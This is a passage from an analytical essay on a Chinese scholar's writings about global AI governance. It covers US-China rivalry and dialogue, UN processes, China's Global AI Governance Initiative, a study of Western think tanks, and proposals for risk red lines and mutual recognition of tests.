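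Since then, the American position has mostly fit Lang's argument. At the India summit in February 2026, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. That month the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails for the reason Lang would expect, that the United States might lose its leadership. In November Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

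However, Washington could not stop the UN process. The panel began its work, and the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue has no power to make rules, as Lang might point out. After other meetings in Geneva that month, Xiao (2026), a vice-dean at Tsinghua University, wrote in *China's vision for global AI governance* that AI was accelerating while its governance was increasingly fragmented, a view Xiao had heard from governments, companies and academics. The American refusal also had limits, since the United States joined China and dozens of other countries in endorsing the India summit's voluntary declaration.

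Rivalry also fails to explain some of the timing. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but it still joined China in the Bletchley Declaration a year later and proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI, which China co-sponsored. The competition was just as serious under Biden as under Trump, so domestic politics and a different view of regulation must partly explain the change in American policy. Rivalry does not easily explain why Britain joined the United States in declining to sign in Paris (DW, 2025), since Britain was hardly competing with France for world leadership. The British government complained that the text was unclear about global governance and included too little on national security.

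### The dialogue between the United States and China

If rivalry prevents cooperation, the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, should find it hardest to cooperate. Their officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, a meeting Lang does not mention. Two years later, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit in Beijing to start new talks on AI safety.

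China and the US held their first round of AI talks in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the talks, CCTV News reported. Including AI in the trade negotiations brought in officials senior enough to make a deal, but it also meant that either side could use AI safety as a bargaining chip in disputes over tariffs. During Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the two governments agreed to hold another round in November and set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as having no major breakthroughs.

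Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain because Bessent referred at one point to "any military decisions" and at another only to major operations. According to EconoTimes' summary, the Chinese foreign ministry said Xi had called for AI to stay under human control, but the ministry described no specific safety mechanism.

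The incident channel is just as vague. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). According to a Chinese commentary, Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (What the November AI dialogue will discuss), the two sides would still have to define a major risk and a serious loss of control, and settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report one. On 24 November a caption to a Caixin commentary by Gilad Abiri (2026) still listed the next round as scheduled for that month.

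Competition continued throughout. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to AsiaOne, Bessent argued that the military agreement had nothing to do with this competition and that American laboratories had to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions could test the improved relations.

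Lang's prediction about unified global rules has therefore held up, but the broader claim that competition makes states less willing to govern AI together needs qualifying, because the American government that rejected global rules was ready to negotiate with its main rival. A deal between two governments is easier to reach than global rules and gives fewer outsiders a say over American companies. Countries without advanced AI companies may benefit if the deal prevents an accident, but they take no part in the talks and have no right to be told about an alert.

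## What Lang recommends and how much comes from the cyberspace work

In the 2025 essay, Lang favours an arrangement centred on the UN, which would give countries without advanced AI companies more of a say. Lang endorses talks at the UN about a new international institution for AI. Governments would test AI systems according to the risk they pose, agree on norms that leave room for national differences, and help poorer countries develop and govern AI. They would not form exclusive blocs to hold other countries back.

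### Where the recommendations come from

Lang presents these ideas as a summary of the Global AI Governance Initiative and adds nothing to them. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs outlined the Initiative's core components on 18 October 2023, the day Xi announced it (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). Lang's list makes the same points in the same order, and in nearly the same words even after translation into Portuguese.

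Two days later China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2023) published the full text, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which has eleven proposals. China's ambassador to the UN then sent it to the Secretary-General with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). This made the initiative a UN document but gave it no legal force.

Lang probably worked from the spokesperson's summary, since several proposals in the full text are missing from both the summary and Lang's list. China asks all countries, especially major ones, to be prudent about military AI. It wants AI to always remain under human control, and suppliers of AI to obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain, which presumably means American restrictions on chips. The proposal on military AI would have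 suited Lang's argument best, since Lang sees military rivalry as a main reason states fail to agree.

Lang's own contribution is the analysis around the list, and the two do not fit together well. In the conclusion, Lang expects collective action to be ineffective while the major powers coordinate so poorly. Lang then says that countries can develop AI together for everyone's benefit if they unite on the basis of equality and mutual respect. But by Lang's own account, the rivals lack mutual respect. A government that fears another's military AI will want a way to check what the other is doing.

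The essay contains no such method. Testing models by level of risk requires someone to decide what counts as high risk, get access to the models and report the results. Companies guard their models as trade secrets and governments guard military models even more closely, so access would be the hardest part to negotiate. Lang does not say who would do the testing or what would happen to a country that ignored a bad result. The Initiative calls for decisions by consensus, which would presumably let that country block any penalty.

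Lang also doesn't say who would pay for capacity-building. The essay lists a Chinese action plan from September 2024, a proposed group of friendly countries at the UN, a centre for cooperation with BRICS members that opened a base in Shanghai in January 2025, and agreements with Vietnam and Cambodia. It gives no budget for any of them. Courses for officials are cheap, but data centres and their electricity are expensive, and whoever pays for them will influence which chips and models a country uses for years.

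Vague recommendations can be easier for states to agree on at this stage. The General Assembly adopted China's resolution on capacity-building by consensus in 2024, and probably would not have if the text had included inspectors and compulsory contributions. But because Lang thinks the problem is that states distrust each other, leaving out verification is a more serious omission than it would be if Lang blamed slow bureaucracies.

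The proposed UN institution is equally undefined. In the Initiative, China supports only discussions about creating one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which Simon (2025), in *Why China's AI initiative is critically important*, describes as a body to guide and regulate AI worldwide. Lang does not mention the proposal, probably because the latest events in the essay date from spring 2025. An organisation that China founds could start work sooner than one that needs the General Assembly's approval, but Washington might well see it as the kind of bloc China objects to.

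### The Wuzhen report

Lang also cites the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance*, from the 2024 Wuzhen summit, a yearly meeting on internet policy that China hosts. Fifteen Chinese institutions launched the report, and Lang does not mention that Lang's own institute was one of them. The report lists the institutions but no individual authors, so it does not show whether Lang helped write it.

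The report is more specific than the essay in some respects. It calls for a governing body under the UN and advises the major powers to set up emergency contacts, two years before China and the United States agreed on a channel for AI incidents. It also describes large technology companies as the main players in making and carrying out global AI rules, whereas Lang gives them hardly any role. But it excludes military AI on the grounds that a separate international process deals with it, so the institutions could describe a complete system of governance without addressing the issue that Lang thinks is most likely to prevent agreement.

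### The 2026 study of Western think tanks

For the 2026 study, Lang and Zhang searched the websites of seven research institutes: RAND, Brookings, the Carnegie Endowment, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI and Bruegel in Brussels. They collected reports, briefs, commentaries, interviews and meeting records on AI and screened the results by hand. They then read the remaining 911 items and assigned each to one of five themes.

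| Theme | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Social impact and domestic regulation | 269 | 29.5% |
| National strategy and great-power competition | 247 | 27.1% |
| Military applications and security risks | 179 | 19.6% |
| Industrial development and markets | 122 | 13.4% |
| International cooperation and global governance | 94 | 10.3% |

Output rose from 150 items in 2023 to 391 in 2025. RAND produced 249 of the 911 items, and RAND, CSET and CSIS together produced 64.2%.

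The exact ranking of the themes is fragile. Lang and Zhang do not report whether a second person coded the same items or how often two coders agreed, and many items could fit more than one theme. An article on chip exports, for example, is about both competition and industry. If a second coder moved a dozen items from domestic regulation to great-power competition, the first two themes would change places, and moving fifteen items to global governance would lift it out of last place. A broader contrast is safer, because competition and military matters together account for 426 items, more than four times as many as global governance.

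The sample is also more American than the phrase "Think Tanks in the West" in the English title suggests. Bruegel, the only European institute, contributed just 28 items, though the study also counts work from the European branches of RAND and Carnegie. The Chinese edition's title is more accurate, as it refers to American and Western think tanks (美西方智库). Lang and Zhang chose the institutes partly by a University of Pennsylvania ranking for 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released. Some of the works they discuss come from outside these institutes, including from *Foreign Affairs* and the *Financial Times*. They also credit Carnegie with a report on exporting American AI that their footnote lists under the Foundation for American Innovation.

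A more serious problem is that Lang and Zhang say they aim to explore how think tanks influence Western policy, but they count publications, which shows what analysts write about. To show influence, they would have had to follow particular proposals into laws or government decisions. They describe channels such as appointments and congressional testimony, but a government may also hire analysts because it already agrees with them.

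The study is more useful as a guide to the arguments, such as the disagreement among American analysts about export controls. Some CSIS authors want stricter enforcement, while others warn that ineffective controls push rivals to develop their own technology. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed in 2025 that the United States rent advanced chips to China and keep the power to cut off access. Lang and Zhang conclude that Western analysts have become more pragmatic, less interested in containing competitors and more interested in winning foreign markets for Western chips, cloud services and models.

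### Three tracks and the advice to China

Lang and Zhang forecast from this survey that relations between China and the West on AI may develop along three parallel tracks. Security controls on advanced chips, cloud computing, the most capable models and military uses will become more systematic and more finely adjusted. The two sides will compete over markets and standards in the Global South by offering systems that are cheaper, easier to use and better suited to local needs. They will also keep up a limited dialogue on testing models, catastrophic risks and nuclear stability.

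The American chip restrictions of November 2026 fit the first track. The talks between the two governments fit the third, but they are weaker evidence of foresight because the study appeared in June 2026, a month after the two leaders agreed to those talks in Beijing, as Tsinghua CISS notes. "Parallel" may also be too hopeful, because a government angry about chips can cancel a meeting about safety.

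Lang and Zhang advise China to take a rational view of competition with the United States, share its experience through its Belt and Road digital network, and make its rules more compatible with those of other countries. They also recommend mutual recognition, under which regulators in one country accept tests approved by regulators in another. A company that had tested a diagnostic system in Shanghai could then sell it in Brazil without repeating every test.

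Mutual recognition is the most practical proposal in Lang's writings on AI. In the 2024 interview, Lang wanted a unified standard but insisted that AI policy is for each state to decide. Mutual recognition offers a way to reconcile the two, since each country keeps its own law and agrees only to trust certain foreign certificates. It works best where regulators want the same thing, such as accurate diagnoses. It would be much harder for chatbots, because Chinese regulators also check for politically sensitive content and most Western ones do not.

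The 2026 study is therefore more pragmatic than the 2025 essay. It assumes that rivalry will continue and recommends seeking useful agreements that can survive it, whereas in the essay Lang hopes for unity. Part of the difference may come from Zhang, or from the study's purpose, which is to advise China. The advice also has a narrower aim. It does not mention the UN, and it treats help for the Global South partly as a means of "expanding the global influence" of China's technology and rules. Poorer countries could gain lower prices and more choice from this competition, but could find it expensive to leave a supplier once their hospitals and ministries depend on it.

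### Li Yan's alternative

Li Yan, who directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, offers a more detailed plan in the same volume from Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. Li also contributed to the 2024 set of commentaries that included Lang's interview. Li wants "small cooperation" to lead to "large mechanisms". Two or a few countries would begin with technical work such as testing models and sharing information about risks. A core group with similar interests would then develop common practices and gradually attract others.

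Li combines this with two warning levels. A red line marks an intolerable risk, meaning a credible path to mass deaths, the collapse of society, the paralysis of critical infrastructure or a threat to human existence. If a system crosses it, developers must stop research and deployment at once and a third party must verify the danger. A yellow line marks unusual abilities or behaviour and leads to closer monitoring and limits on use. Li also lists uses to prohibit, such as lethal attacks without human supervision, help with weapons of mass destruction, and AI systems that copy themselves without human approval.

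These proposals fill some of the gaps in Lang's essay, because they specify a trigger, a consequence and an outside check. They also resemble Lang's 2014 advice to clarify bottom lines first, which Lang does not repeat in the writings on AI. But Li does not say who would appoint the third party or force a powerful country to stop. A government whose company was ahead would have reason to dispute that anyone had crossed a line.

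The core group raises a different difficulty, since China opposes exclusive blocs. Li would presumably answer that the group is open to newcomers, but that is only partly reassuring because countries that join late usually have to accept rules they did not write. Still, the idea has support on both sides. Lang and Zhang describe a 2024 RAND Europe report for the British government that recommends starting with easier issues, non-binding arrangements or smaller groups and building trust from there.

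### What carries over from cyberspace

Lang does not directly compare AI governance with cyberspace governance in the writings on AI, so any influence from the earlier work has to be inferred. That influence seems large in the explanation of why states disagree and small in the recommendations, which mostly follow government policy. The 2026 study comes closest to a comparison when it reports Michael Vermeer's suggestion that governments could leave much of AI governance to the private sector, as they did with the internet, if the risks prove limited. Lang thinks AI may threaten national security more than nuclear weapons do, so by Vermeer's test the internet would be a poor model.

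Sovereignty carries over most clearly from the cyberspace work, though its meaning has shifted. In disputes over the internet, it mostly meant a state's authority over networks and information on its territory. In *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), the foreign ministry also uses it to mean that each country may choose its own AI technologies and suppliers, and that nobody should force it to take sides. This appeals to countries that want to buy from both China and the United States. It is less useful to countries that cannot afford technology from either. A state that runs its public services on a foreign model may also have legal authority over the model without being able to inspect or replace it.

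The UN is also central to China's positions on both internet and AI governance, but its task differs. Supporters of multilateral internet governance wanted to transfer existing powers, above all over domain names, from a private organisation to governments. AI has no equivalent of the root zone, the central list of top-level domains. The UN therefore doesn't have to replace an existing manager, but it also has no single point of control through which to put its rules into effect.

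Xu Peixi, who directs a centre on cyberspace governance at the Communication University of China, argues that the UN has achieved less on AI than it had on the internet. A UN working group defined internet governance in 2005, but the UN still has no equivalent definition for AI. Talks on cyber arms control began in 1998, and talks on autonomous weapons began in 2013. Xu also credits the UN with preventing the internet from fragmenting for over two decades, which seems too generous, since engineers, network operators and ICANN did most of that work. Xu expects AI to be harder to govern because the security risks are greater, the technology is more demanding and the great powers compete more intensely.

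The UN's forums on cyberspace and AI also differ in what they may discuss. In 2026, governments launched a permanent UN mechanism to deal with cyberspace as a matter of international security, while the new scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI may cover only non-military uses. Only the cyber mechanism therefore covers the contest that Lang considered most important in 2014.

Lang repeats the contrast between cooperation on crime and competition over war in the 2025 essay, but it is less convincing for AI. Lang counts disinformation and automated cyberattacks among the threats that all countries share, but governments also spread disinformation and attack foreign networks. China's Initiative opposes the use of AI to manipulate opinion and interfere in other countries' affairs, which suggests that it is aimed at states as well as criminals. Lang would have done better to ask who is responsible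 for each attack, since the same false video may be a fraud in one case and a government operation in another.

The older argument about cyberspace applies least well to companies and engineers. The position paper gives governments the lead, invites others to take part, and rejects private or "small-circle" governance as a replacement for rules between states. The internet's engineers mostly worked with published standards, whereas the leading AI companies keep much of their work secret and can refuse government requests. Li cites a 2026 case in which the US Department of War put Anthropic on a restricted list after the company declined to supply its models for autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance. Rules negotiated only by states might not cover such decisions, though a state can also punish a company for making them.

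Lang's main addition to the cyberspace work is development. In 2014 Lang argued that insecurity created the demand for rules, but in the 2025 essay Lang also treats unequal access to AI as a reason to cooperate. This reflects a general turn in Chinese writing. A Fudan report for the 2026 World AI Conference finds that capacity-building and affordable access are becoming more prominent, and warns that without effective cooperation developing countries may remain data suppliers, consumers and followers of rules set by others. China also has more to offer than it did in 2014, so the development argument now serves its commercial interests as well as its diplomacy.

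AI could be easier to govern than cyberspace because the data centres that train the most capable models are visible from the air, and inspectors could at least count the chips in them, even if they could not tell what a model was for. A programmer can write a cyberweapon on a laptop, and no inspector would know where to look. Inspecting data centres would give governments a starting point for verification, which Lang's essay lacks. Lang and Zhang cite a 2025 article by Yoshua Bengio and others that proposes verification research as a relatively low-risk subject for geopolitical rivals to work on together.
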